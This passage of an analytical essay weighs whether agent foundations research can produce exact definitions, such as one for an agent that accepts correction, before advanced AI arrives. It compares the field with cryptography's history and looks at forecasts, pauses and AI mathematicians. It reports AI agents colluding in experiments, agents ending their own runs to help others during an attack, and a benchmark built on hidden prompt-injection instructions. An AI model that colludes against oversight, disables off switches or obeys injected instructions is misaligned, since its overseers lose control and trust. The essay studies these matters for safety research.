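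A panel of experts convened by the Forecasting Research Institute gives far later dates. In April and May 2026, the institute asked them about AI that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median chance of 80% that most of the panel will agree such AI exists before 2100. If it comes by then, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median year for superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, is 2047.

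These forecasts predate METR's report, and the panel seems to have been too cautious about AI before. The median expert predicted that the longest software task AI could complete 80% of the time would reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new model. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored eighteen months of predictions and found that superforecasters had underestimated progress most and experts somewhat less. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they predicted would happen in six months usually took between six and eighteen.

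The table counts years from the end of 2026.

| Deadline | Years left | Chance of a definition in time | Chance if success within thirty years were certain | Forecasts near this date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 1 | 2% | 6% | Lifland and colleagues, for a superhuman AI researcher |
| End of 2028 | 2 | 4% | 11% | Zvi would be surprised if nothing close to one existed |
| End of 2030 | 4 | 8% | 22% | Lifland's own median before METR's report |
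| End of 2036 | 10 | 21% | 56% | |
| End of 2039 | 13 | 27% | 72% | A quarter of the experts' probability, if it comes before 2100 |
| End of 2044 or later | 18 or more | 37.5% | 100% | The experts' median of 2050 and the superforecasters' of 2047 |

Nobody knows the deadline, so it makes more sense to average over the possible dates. The panel's figures amount to about a 20% chance of such AI by 2039 (80% of 25%) and 40% by 2050 (80% of 50%). If we spread those chances evenly between the dates, the chance that such AI hasn't yet arrived averages 86% over the next eighteen years. The chance of a definition in time is then 0.375 × 0.86, or about 32%. For someone who trusts the AI Futures Project's date of 2027, it's about 2%. The choice of date changes the estimate more than most disagreements about whether logical induction or natural latents are important.

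The two groups are also forecasting different events. AI systems could be doing most of the research on their own successors years before AI can do every desk job at a competitive price. The earlier event may matter more to agent foundations, because people will then need an explanation of why one agent can trust the next.

### Would more people help?

Nate Soares doubts that new recruits could make up for lost years. Many people can study the behaviour of existing AI systems in parallel, because each can make separate observations, but he thinks finding the right concepts is mostly serial work, in which each step has to wait for the one before. In his reading of the history of mathematics and physics, researchers often build a field on a slightly wrong framework, and then a new generation, trained in it but not committed to it, finds a better one. If alignment needs three such rounds, he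 argues, they won't fit into five years, however many people join.

In his toy model, alignment needs about 25 years of serial work and AI is 26 years away. Bringing AI forward by two years is then fatal, even if the world gets 900 researcher-years of other safety work in return. He uses this model to argue against people who develop more capable AI on the grounds that safety researchers need real systems to study. Even if they are right that many more people will work on the problem once such systems exist, the serial work would still be unfinished, because the extra people would arrive with only a few years left.

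Soares also finds that strong alignment researchers rarely speed one another up. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Christiano, John Wentworth and Vanessa Kosoy, for example, each follow a separate intuition. If each of their approaches would work but take thirty years, a hundred more such researchers would save no time. Soares has tried several times, without success, to get people who could lead research to pursue the same direction. He thinks a good collaborator and practical support might double a leading researcher's speed.

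As he admits, different approaches would take different lengths of time, which changes the calculation. Suppose each approach takes between 20 and 40 years, with every length equally likely. On average, one researcher will need 30 years, the fastest of four will need 24, and the fastest of nine will need 22. However many researchers are added, nobody finishes in under 20. If the range is instead 0 to 60 years, one researcher still needs 30 years on average, but the fastest of four needs only 12 and the fastest of nine needs six. How much adding researchers helps therefore depends heavily on whether every route to a definition is long or whether a few are short and nobody knows which.

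Public cryptography grew from a handful of people to more than fifty between 1976 and 1981, and the field defined semantic security a year later. The steps came one after another, from public keys through RSA and mental poker to semantic security, but each took only a year or two, largely because somebody new was ready to work on it. Serial work needn't be slow if people publish quickly and agree on the next problem.

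One reader who supports Soares's argument believes that difficult new fields need 30 to 40 years to mature, and couldn't think of any group that had done it faster. Cryptography looks like a counterexample, since researchers working in public took about fifteen years to get from the first public-key paper to a definition of security that covers attackers who can get ciphertexts decrypted. It still fits Soares's point about generations, because Goldwasser and Micali were graduate students who learned the field when public keys were already part of it, but that generation arrived after six years instead of thirty.

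We can't tell how much of this speed came from having more people in the field. Only thirteen people made the main contributions to the definition, so growth may have helped mainly by making it more likely that the field included the few who would see the next step.

MIRI tried to make its work easier to divide among more people. In 2018 Nate Soares wrote that its new, more experimental programme seemed to "give out its own guideposts" more than agent foundations did. MIRI had required recruits to share its researchers' taste in problems very closely, but it now thought it could relax this requirement and make progress with good engineers from many backgrounds. Two years later Soares judged that the programme had largely failed. It was the most determined attempt to involve many people in finding concepts, though its failure doesn't show that this is impossible.

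Agent foundations has some chains of results like those that made cryptography progress quickly, such as the work on programs that cooperate after reading each other's code. But these chains are short, and each step takes years. The organisations that worked on the field in 2025 had only eight people in total, so often nobody is free to take the next step.

### Can AI mathematicians do it?

AI systems could speed up the work more than new recruits could, since they might shorten the serial steps. They are already doing serious mathematics. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a median expert forecast of a 60% chance that AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. These are famous problems with a million-dollar prize each. In September 2026, AI Frontiers listed one of them, about the Navier–Stokes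 equations that describe how fluids move, as solved by an unreleased OpenAI model.

AI Frontiers also credits Anthropic's Claude Fable with disproving the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, and mentions ten problems that OpenAI said its Astra model had solved or brought much closer to a solution. These results differ in how easily people can check them. According to the Jacobian conjecture, a function built from polynomials can be undone by another polynomial function if its Jacobian determinant is a constant other than zero. Anyone with an explicit counterexample can verify it by calculating the determinant and finding two points that the function sends to the same place. Checking a long proof about fluids takes experts or proof-checking software. AI Frontiers treats the Navier–Stokes problem as settled without naming anyone who checked the proof, so it's safer to call the result a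 claim.

The same commentary reports progress in breaking ciphers. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found new attacks on two algorithms. One was a simplified version of AES, the standard cipher for data protected by a shared key. The other, which NIST was evaluating, was meant to resist quantum computers. In August 2026, researchers who acknowledged help from AI published an attack on McEliece, a public-key scheme that had survived for nearly fifty years. By preliminary estimates, the attack takes less work than NIST's security thresholds require.

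AI Frontiers attributes these successes to how easy the answers are to verify. An attack either recovers the key or doesn't, so developers can reward a model for success millions of times during training and start it on weakened ciphers before moving to stronger ones. Theorems that someone has already stated precisely are similar, because software can check a formal proof.

A computer can't check a choice of definition the way it can check a proof. Goldwasser and Micali's great achievement was deciding to count any advantage over guessing as a failure, rather than proving something hard. A computer could have checked their reduction, but not whether semantic security was what people wanted from encryption. Agent foundations already has plenty of theorems but lacks a definition that makes them worth proving.

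Some evidence suggests that AI's skill extends beyond proofs. In August, AI Futures Project mentioned preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at "research taste", the ability to pick ideas worth pursuing. But P-Zero tested taste on tasks with verifiable answers, which is the part of the job where we would expect AI to do well. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR's findings in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that AI speeds up the company's research, but that METR concluded it can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model. Naam's figures on real tasks also suggest that ability on problems with a marked answer carries over badly to messier work. Nobody has yet published a case, or at least not one as well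 known as AI's proofs, in which an AI system proposed a definition that specialists adopted.

Even so, AI could help a lot with definitions by finding counterexamples like the marked cards. If someone proposed a formal condition for an agent that accepts correction, an AI could search for agents that meet the condition and still disable their off switches. A mathematician could check each candidate, which would be more useful than arguing about whether the condition sounds right. A good AI mathematician might have found the mismatch between Goldwasser and Micali's two definitions in an afternoon, but people would still have had to decide what to change.

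The speed-up would have to be large, though. In the calculation above, the field needs eighteen more years to reach its full 37.5% chance of success. AI would have to make the work 4.5 times as fast to finish those years' work in four, and eighteen times as fast to finish it in one. If AI doubled the pace, as METR estimates for Anthropic's progress on well-defined tasks, the chance of success in four years would rise from 8% to 17%. Anthropic's employees reported being about twelve times as productive with the company's best internal model, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). Infobae reports that METR considered those answers very weak evidence, partly because one person's gain in speed isn't the whole company's. A small group of theorists with enough computing power might gain more than a large company does, or less if their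 work is limited by thinking and judgment.

The same systems would also help people build more powerful AI. David Manheim, who worked with Garrabrant on Goodhart's law, expects general-purpose AI to help with mathematical safety research, but no more than it helps make AI more capable. He therefore considers such AI a net loss and would prefer a pause. His worry is strongest for conceptual work, because a system that could invent the missing concepts may be close to the kind of system people needed them for. Soares and Fallenstein's warning against delegating the task to AI applies here too. A system that only proves theorems or finds counterexamples is less worrying, since its users can check its output.

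### Buying time

If the work can't go faster, people could try to delay advanced AI. MIRI has campaigned for this since it gave up on finishing the technical work in time. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed. METR researchers who were inside Anthropic at the time found that its progress had roughly doubled in speed.

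After METR's report, calls to delay advanced AI became more urgent. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. According to Zvi, Christiano called for a pause until alignment and security are in much better shape. The AI Futures Project had already published its Plan A proposal, which would use global rules to postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, according to Sözcü's *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı*.

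In the example, moving the deadline from the end of 2030 to the end of 2040 raises the chance of having a definition in time from 8% to 29%. No other proposal here raises it as much while assuming so little about what researchers can achieve. A two-year pause would add only four percentage points.

Eight people working for fourteen years, until 2040, would supply 112 researcher-years. If the field has done a tenth of the work, as one pessimist suggested, the rest would take roughly 500 to 1,400 researcher-years, which would require 36 to 100 people working throughout that period. This estimate treats every year as equally productive, but public cryptography made little progress for years after 1949. A pause in AI development without money for research would mostly postpone the problem.

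A pause today would leave researchers with systems that carry out long tasks, which they could study while they work on the theory. That answers the people Soares criticises, who want better AI now so that safety researchers have real systems to study. Their argument weakens as existing systems improve, while his argument about serial time is unaffected.

This depends on whether governments and companies would hold back, and for how long. The forecasts of 2027 assume that they won't. Someone who gives a ten-year delay a 10% chance should add only about two percentage points to the 8%, a tenth of the 21 points that the delay would add. MIRI's leaders could reasonably think that raising the chance of a delay does more good than hiring another theorist, even one whose work they consider excellent.

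### What unfinished work is worth

The calculation so far leaves out the value of anything short of a complete definition. Manheim thinks this misses much of the value of mathematical work. He was replying to Yudkowsky, who had come to believe that too little time was left for agent foundations to have much effect. Manheim called that conclusion premature at best.

His most practical argument is that theory helps people who work on present-day systems. He points out that many machine learning safety projects study problems that theorists identified years earlier. Learned optimisation, for example, led to experiments at Anthropic without a finished theory of agents behind it. But agent foundations gave the experimenters a description of something that could go wrong. Its theorems have influenced work on real systems much less, so the example supports searching for new failure modes more than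 it supports another decade of proofs.

Manheim also argues that controlling moderately capable AI is a different problem from controlling AI far beyond human ability. Oversight, regulation and limits on use might be enough to control moderately capable AI for ten or even twenty years, and theorists could use that time to prepare for the more capable systems. This was a reasonable hope when he wrote, but Lifland and colleagues now expect AI that dominates experts in every field soon after AI that can take over research. If they are right, theorists may have only months between the two, though they may still have a decade if the Forecasting Research Institute's experts are closer to the truth.

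Nobody knows which forecast is right, so suppose you give equal weight to a two-year deadline and to the panel's spread of dates. The chance of a definition in time is 4% under the first and 32% under the second, which averages to 18%, and nearly nine-tenths of that comes from the possibility that the panel is right. Agent foundations is therefore mainly a bet that AI will take longer than the most worried forecasters expect. Zvi argues that a good plan for AI has to work whether or not superintelligence arrives by 2027. On that view, it makes sense for a few theorists to work on the longer future, provided that others deal with the next two years.

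Agent foundations research would cost little. Manheim argues that safety research has enough money to fund mathematicians without taking it from work on language models, and that people suited to the mathematics aren't always suited to the programming. He agrees that neglecting more immediate work for the sake of the mathematics would be foolish. One of his readers adds that theorists don't need large computers or teams of engineers.

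Agent foundations research can do harm even if it costs little. Another reader, who had kept several ideas private for over a year, often found that thinking about agents led to ideas that could make AI more capable. A theorem about the limits of planning, for example, might also help someone design a better planner. Soares thinks unusual theoretical work is less likely than mainstream work to bring advanced AI closer. But if it does, it could bring it much closer, because others may not be close to having the same idea. He still wants more people to do this work, as long as they are careful about what they publish.

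The other danger is that people will trust an unfinished concept too much. Cryptographers had reasons to trust SIKE, a scheme meant to withstand quantum computers, and it had passed NIST's initial tests. In 2022, as AI Frontiers recounts, researchers broke it in an hour on an ordinary PC. Its users could at least switch to another scheme. Armstrong's utility indifference could mislead people in a different way, because its theorem can be true and still leave out something important. A company could honestly report that its agent gains nothing by stopping people from pressing the off switch. A regulator who hadn't read the proof might not think to ask whether the agent would put an off switch in the next agent it builds.

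## What evidence would settle the dispute?

A correct proof doesn't show that a definition is good. Rogaway thinks people mostly find out afterwards whether it is. He judges a definition mainly by how many people and papers use it and whether those people go on to say anything interesting. Semantic security did very well by this standard. In 2004, 22 years after it appeared, roughly half the papers at cryptography's top conferences belonged to the tradition it had started, and web browsers authenticated messages with a method from that tradition.

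Someone deciding now whether to fund agent foundations can't wait 22 years. But some of what made semantic security useful was visible much earlier, and people can look for the same things in agent foundations.

### Five signs of a good definition

Rogaway advises defining what an object is separately from how good it is. His example is a generator, a function that stretches a short random string of bits into a longer string that should also look random. A function that turns every 100-bit string into 200 zeros is still a generator, but a bad one, because a program can tell its output from random bits almost every time. Since bad generators still count as generators, researchers can score every proposal on the same scale.

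Agent foundations struggles to define the object it studies, as well as the quality that object should have, because it's hard to say exactly what counts as an agent or its off switch. Once a definition covers both the object and the quality, there are five signs that it's a good one.

1. People who start from different ideas arrive at equivalent definitions.
2. People outside the original group use it in their own work.
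3. It accounts for failures people already know about, and they find new ones with it.
4. Someone can show that a real system meets it.
5. Critics search for bad systems that meet it and good systems that don't, and come back with nothing.

Semantic security didn't show all of these at once. Goldwasser and Micali presented a scheme that met their definition in the same paper, and the definition ruled out the marked cards from the start. Proofs of equivalence took six more years, and practical use took longer still. Goldwasser and Micali's scheme was insecure against stronger attackers, but cryptographers could repair the definition by giving the attacker more power in the same game.

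The best example of finding new failures comes from a later definition in the same tradition. Around 2001 the NSA proposed a fast way to encrypt and authenticate messages together. Rogaway broke it within hours, and others soon did too. He says he isn't skilled at attacks, but he understood the definition of what such a scheme should do, and he thinks the NSA's designers must not have.

He also argues that people invent definitions rather than discover them. Even for shared-key encryption, he now prefers a definition quite different from the one he helped write in 1997. If he's right, researchers with the same training may agree only because of that training, so the first sign is stronger evidence when the definitions come from people with different backgrounds. Alex Altair and others in agent foundations expect to find natural concepts that don't depend on who is looking. Independent agreement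 would be the best evidence that such concepts exist.

### Logical induction after ten years

Logical induction, the market in mathematical statements, is the field's best-known definition and dates from 2016. It defines the object separately from the object's quality, as Rogaway recommends. The object is any computable series of price lists, and its quality depends on whether an efficient trader can exploit it. A market that prices every statement at 50 cents forever fits the definition of the object, but its quality is poor because a trader can wait until someone proves a statement and then buy it for 50 cents when it is worth a dollar.

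No well-known definition from a different starting point has turned out to be equivalent to it. The most similar ones come from older statistical methods for choosing forecasts so that nobody can get rich by betting against them, but these are more like precursors than independent discoveries. Reflective oracles may be a better candidate for the first sign. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) proves that there is an oracle whose answers match what a predictor relying on that oracle would compute, which is a similar kind of self-consistency. A proof that the two definitions are equivalent would be much stronger evidence than this resemblance.

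Outsiders noticed logical induction early. The complexity theorist Aaronson mentioned the "major 130-page paper" in *Stuff That's Happened* soon after it came out, because his readers had often asked about the problem it addresses. Ten years later, people still cite and teach it. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) cites it. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians, introduces it through FairBot, a program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will. Logical induction is one answer to what FairBot should believe before its time-limited search for a proof ends. This shows continuing interest, but a citation or a textbook explanation is weaker evidence than someone using the definition to solve their own problem, as Oesterheld and Conitzer did when they adapted it to decisions.

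Researchers in a neighbouring subject consider the problem open. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, look for probabilities over a language rich enough for science, which has to include arithmetic, and would like them to be computable. An influential earlier framework gives every truth of arithmetic probability 1. Defining those probabilities within arithmetic would also define arithmetical truth there, which Alfred Tarski proved impossible. Mercier and colleagues instead base their framework on provability, and its probabilities are definable but still not computable. They believe the literature contains no fully satisfying framework for computable probabilities of this kind.

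Logical induction avoids the difficulty by defining a reasoner that keeps improving rather than one fixed set of probabilities. A program can compute the prices for any given day, but no program can compute the final values that the prices approach. The choice is reasonable and may satisfy people who want such a reasoner, but it will disappoint those who want fixed probabilities, which helps explain why the search for other definitions continues.

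Its record on finding failures is weaker. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter version of the original paper, gives the intuition that if the prices miss a pattern that some efficient method can detect, a trader can exploit the market. This suggests testing real AI systems by asking a language model for the probabilities of thousands of unproved statements and letting programs bet against them. But philosophers have used bets to expose inconsistent beliefs since the 1920s, so logical induction would deserve credit only if it led someone to a flaw that the older tests miss. There is no well-known case of this.

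The fourth and fifth signs have the same problem. A lemma in *Logical Induction* (2016) implies that a market that meets the criterion will still meet it if someone changes its prices on any finite number of days. So a reasoner that gives every statement a probability of 50% for a million years, and only then starts behaving sensibly, can also meet it. For anyone who needs answers sooner, that is a bad system that meets the definition. The lemma also implies that nobody can find out whether a real system meets the criterion by watching it, however long they watch.

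Semantic security had a milder form of this problem until Bellare and Rogaway quantified each attacker's advantage. The equivalent for logical induction would be a limit on how much a trader of a given speed can win by a given day, and a practical program that keeps winnings within that limit. In 1992, when semantic security was as old as logical induction is now, it had working schemes, equivalent definitions and a series of stronger versions, so this comparison favours the critics.

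### Programs that read each other

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) is newer and better evidence. It studies programs like FairBot whose proofs may not exceed a fixed length. The team wrote the theory in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, and determined the outcome of a match between two such programs that Critch and colleagues had left open. The researchers work at ETH Zürich and several other institutions, and none of them belonged to MIRI's original group. Cryptography grew once newcomers had problems whose solutions others would recognise, and this part of agent foundations now has such problems.

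They also changed the theory to bring it closer to real AI. Each program receives only probabilities for which program it faces, rather than its opponent's entire code, and a designer can decide how informative these probabilities are. They used the prisoner's dilemma to represent two AI systems that should report each other's misbehaviour but could both gain by keeping quiet. In their experiments, the more the programs knew about each other, the more they colluded.

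This could become a case of the third sign. Duclaux and colleagues mention that some of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face ended their own runs to get information for others, which is puzzling if each agent pursues only its own score. Their theory might explain this, though nobody has shown that those agents cooperated for the reason it gives. The theory also predicts that agents meant to check each other will collude less if they know less about each other, and people can test this on language models.

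The remaining signs are mixed. Proof-based and simulation-based programs reach cooperation by different routes, which is encouraging but doesn't prove that two definitions are equivalent. Real programs meet the definitions, and a computer has checked the proofs, but the programs are only a few lines long. No AI system today can prove theorems about how another large model will behave.

### It depends what the work is for

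People who apply these signs may still disagree because they expect different things from the work. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) identifies four arguments for the part of MIRI's agenda on designing reliable agents.

The most modest argument for agent foundations is that it produces useful by-products. Wei Dai, for example, has argued that decision theory helps people understand how an AI with a flawed decision procedure might fail. Agent foundations has arguably produced such by-products already, since its description of learned optimisation led to experiments at Anthropic. But many kinds of research have useful by-products, so this argument doesn't show that agent foundations deserves priority over any of them.

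MIRI's staff have mostly argued for deconfusion. They compare building advanced AI without it to planning a trip to the Moon without calculus or Newton's physics. On this view, the work could succeed without ever producing a finished theory, which makes failure hard to recognise. The relevant evidence would be researchers making fewer mistakes and noticing more of other people's, as less confused people should. The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo objects that machine learning research also reduces confusion. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, argues that an imprecise theory is too many steps away from real systems to help.

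A more ambitious aim is to specify an agent exactly enough to build it from the ground up. One such agent would settle the dispute. Demski wrote in 2020 that he expected such a specification to be possible eventually, but Paul Christiano has suggested that good reasoning may be too messy for an elegant theory.

The most ambitious aim is to predict how any agent will behave, including one that somebody trained without understanding it. Rice and Manheim found nobody at MIRI who claimed this, though critics sometimes assumed it. John Wentworth said he was working towards it, and compared the theory he wants to statistical mechanics, which physicists use to predict how a gas behaves without calculating the path of every particle. The test would be whether the theory correctly predicts the behaviour of models that its inventors didn't build.

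Specifying an agent requires understanding at least one advanced AI, while prediction requires understanding all of them. Prediction therefore seems much harder, but deep learning has made it more relevant, because a predictive theory would apply to the systems AI companies already have. A theory of how to build one trustworthy agent helps only if those companies abandon their present methods for it.

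Rice and Manheim also give three conditions for the agenda to be promising: AI safety matters, at least one of the three more ambitious arguments holds, and safety research based on machine learning is unlikely to succeed. So some of the relevant evidence comes from outside agent foundations. If companies learn to keep very capable agents under control by training and monitoring them, the agenda loses its claim to priority even if its definitions show all five signs.

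### Definitions from cryptographers

An exact definition could also come from outside agent foundations. Cryptographers and security researchers have begun to write games for AI agents like the one that defines secure encryption. Villa and colleagues define an "AIOracle" as a pair of procedures, one that learns a model from data and one that produces a result from a prompt and its context. They also define a condition φ, which is true of a result if the result is helpful and harmless. They list powers an attacker might have, such as seeing the model, tampering with its training data or changing the context it reads. The attacker wins if the system produces a result that violates φ.

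As in Goldwasser and Micali's definition, only the attacker's improvement over a baseline counts. If a system gives bad results 5% of the time when nobody is attacking it, and an attacker can raise that to 7%, the attacker's advantage is two percentage points. Villa and colleagues also prove that combining two secure systems, one that proposes results and another that filters them, can produce a system that meets both parts of φ.

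But they take φ as given. They write that no algorithm can define the correctness or usefulness of a general-purpose system's answers. Their example is a user who asks "what is my next meeting?" and is told that it's the one after the current meeting, which is correct but useless. Their attacker is always someone other than the model. Agent foundations is mostly about what φ should be when the danger comes from the agent itself, so this work leaves the field's main question open.

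*AgentSecBench* (2026) uses narrow games with outcomes a computer can check, instead of a general φ. In one, a document contains hidden instructions to repeat a random string, and the attacker wins if the string appears in the model's answer. This is easy to test on real systems, but a model that passes may still fail in many other ways. Researchers haven't settled on a common approach. A month after Villa and colleagues' paper, *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) still listed formal security models for agents as missing.

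Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government funder, is paying for related work. Its *Scaling Trust* programme (2026) plans tools that let AI agents negotiate and make binding agreements for their users, with a public arena where teams attack one another's designs. The criteria for success include formal guarantees and adoption by industry. ARIA deliberately separates coordination from alignment, and expects to make progress even with "'stupid' and 'misaligned' agents". But the separation isn't complete, because an agent has to turn its user's vague wishes into a formal policy before it can negotiate, and ARIA asks how to avoid losing control of an agent that gets those wishes wrong.

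If these efforts succeed, defenders of agent foundations will have been right that exact definitions for agents are possible and worth having. But critics will have the better case on where to look for them. Rogaway recommends defining things that practitioners are already trying to do, and Villa and colleagues did that within a few years of the first widely used AI agents. Success would support the case for agent foundations itself only if the security researchers needed its concepts, for example to write a φ for an agent that accepts correction. If they can write one without those concepts, the programme was unnecessary for that purpose.

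### Evidence that can't settle it

Cryptography's thirty-three years can't settle the dispute, because a single case doesn't show how often slow searches succeed. Even within cryptography, the time a definition took is a poor guide to how hard it was. Researchers defined authenticated encryption only around 2000, but Rogaway thinks they could have defined it ten or twenty years earlier. They thought anyone who wanted both secrecy and authenticity could simply encrypt and authenticate, and didn't notice there was anything left to define.

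A count of papers isn't enough either, although Rogaway's main measure includes one. By 2012, more than 17,000 scholarly articles mentioned zero-knowledge proofs, which let people prove that a statement is true without revealing why. Yet Rogaway thought these proofs, in their traditional form, had had little effect on practice. ARIA now describes the wider family of techniques that includes them as becoming practical. So the 2012 count showed that the idea fascinated researchers, but not whether anyone would need it. Rogaway has also worked on a popular problem that he considered nearly pointless.

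An observation is useful only if it's much more likely when the programme is going to work than when it isn't, or vice versa. More theorems, praise from one eminent person or MIRI's loss of hope won't decide the matter, because all of these could happen either way.

### Observations to 2030

The dates below are judgments, and both sides would do better to agree on their own dates in advance. If AI systems take over AI research before these dates, critics will have been right that the work was too late, but we still won't know whether it would have succeeded with more time.

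| By the end of | Observation | If it happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | In tests on real AI agents, those that know less about each other collude less | Critics should concede that the theory of programs that read each other predicts something about trained systems | If the tests find no such effect, defenders should concede that the theory doesn't describe today's agents. If nobody runs them, neither side should concede anything |
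| 2028 | Someone puts limits on a trader's winnings by a given day, and uses them to find a flaw in an AI's probabilities that older tests miss | Critics should concede that logical induction applies to real systems | Defenders should concede that their best-known definition has had no practical use in twelve years |
| 2028 | Security researchers write an exact condition for an agent that accepts correction, and it holds up under attack | If it relies on concepts from agent foundations, critics should concede that the field was needed. If it doesn't, defenders should concede that it wasn't | Critics should concede that the problem is hard for other people too |
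| 2029 | A company that trains leading models uses one of the field's definitions in a published safety test | Critics should concede that outsiders find the work useful | Defenders should concede that its direct practical value is still unproven, fifteen years after the agenda |
| 2030 | Someone proves that natural latents and condensation are equivalent, or that either is equivalent to a definition from outside the field | Critics should concede that the field has probably found a real concept | Defenders should concede that their evidence for natural concepts is weaker than cryptography's was after six years |
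| 2030 | Someone builds a simple working agent, proves that it accepts correction and passes this on to its successors, and the definition survives a year of public attempts to find counterexamples | Critics should concede that exact specification is possible | Defenders should stop citing exact specification as a reason for funding in the near term |
| 2030 | Companies keep very capable agents under control with methods that owe nothing to agent foundations | Defenders should concede that the field didn't deserve priority | If they have tried and failed, critics should concede that the main alternative hasn't worked either |
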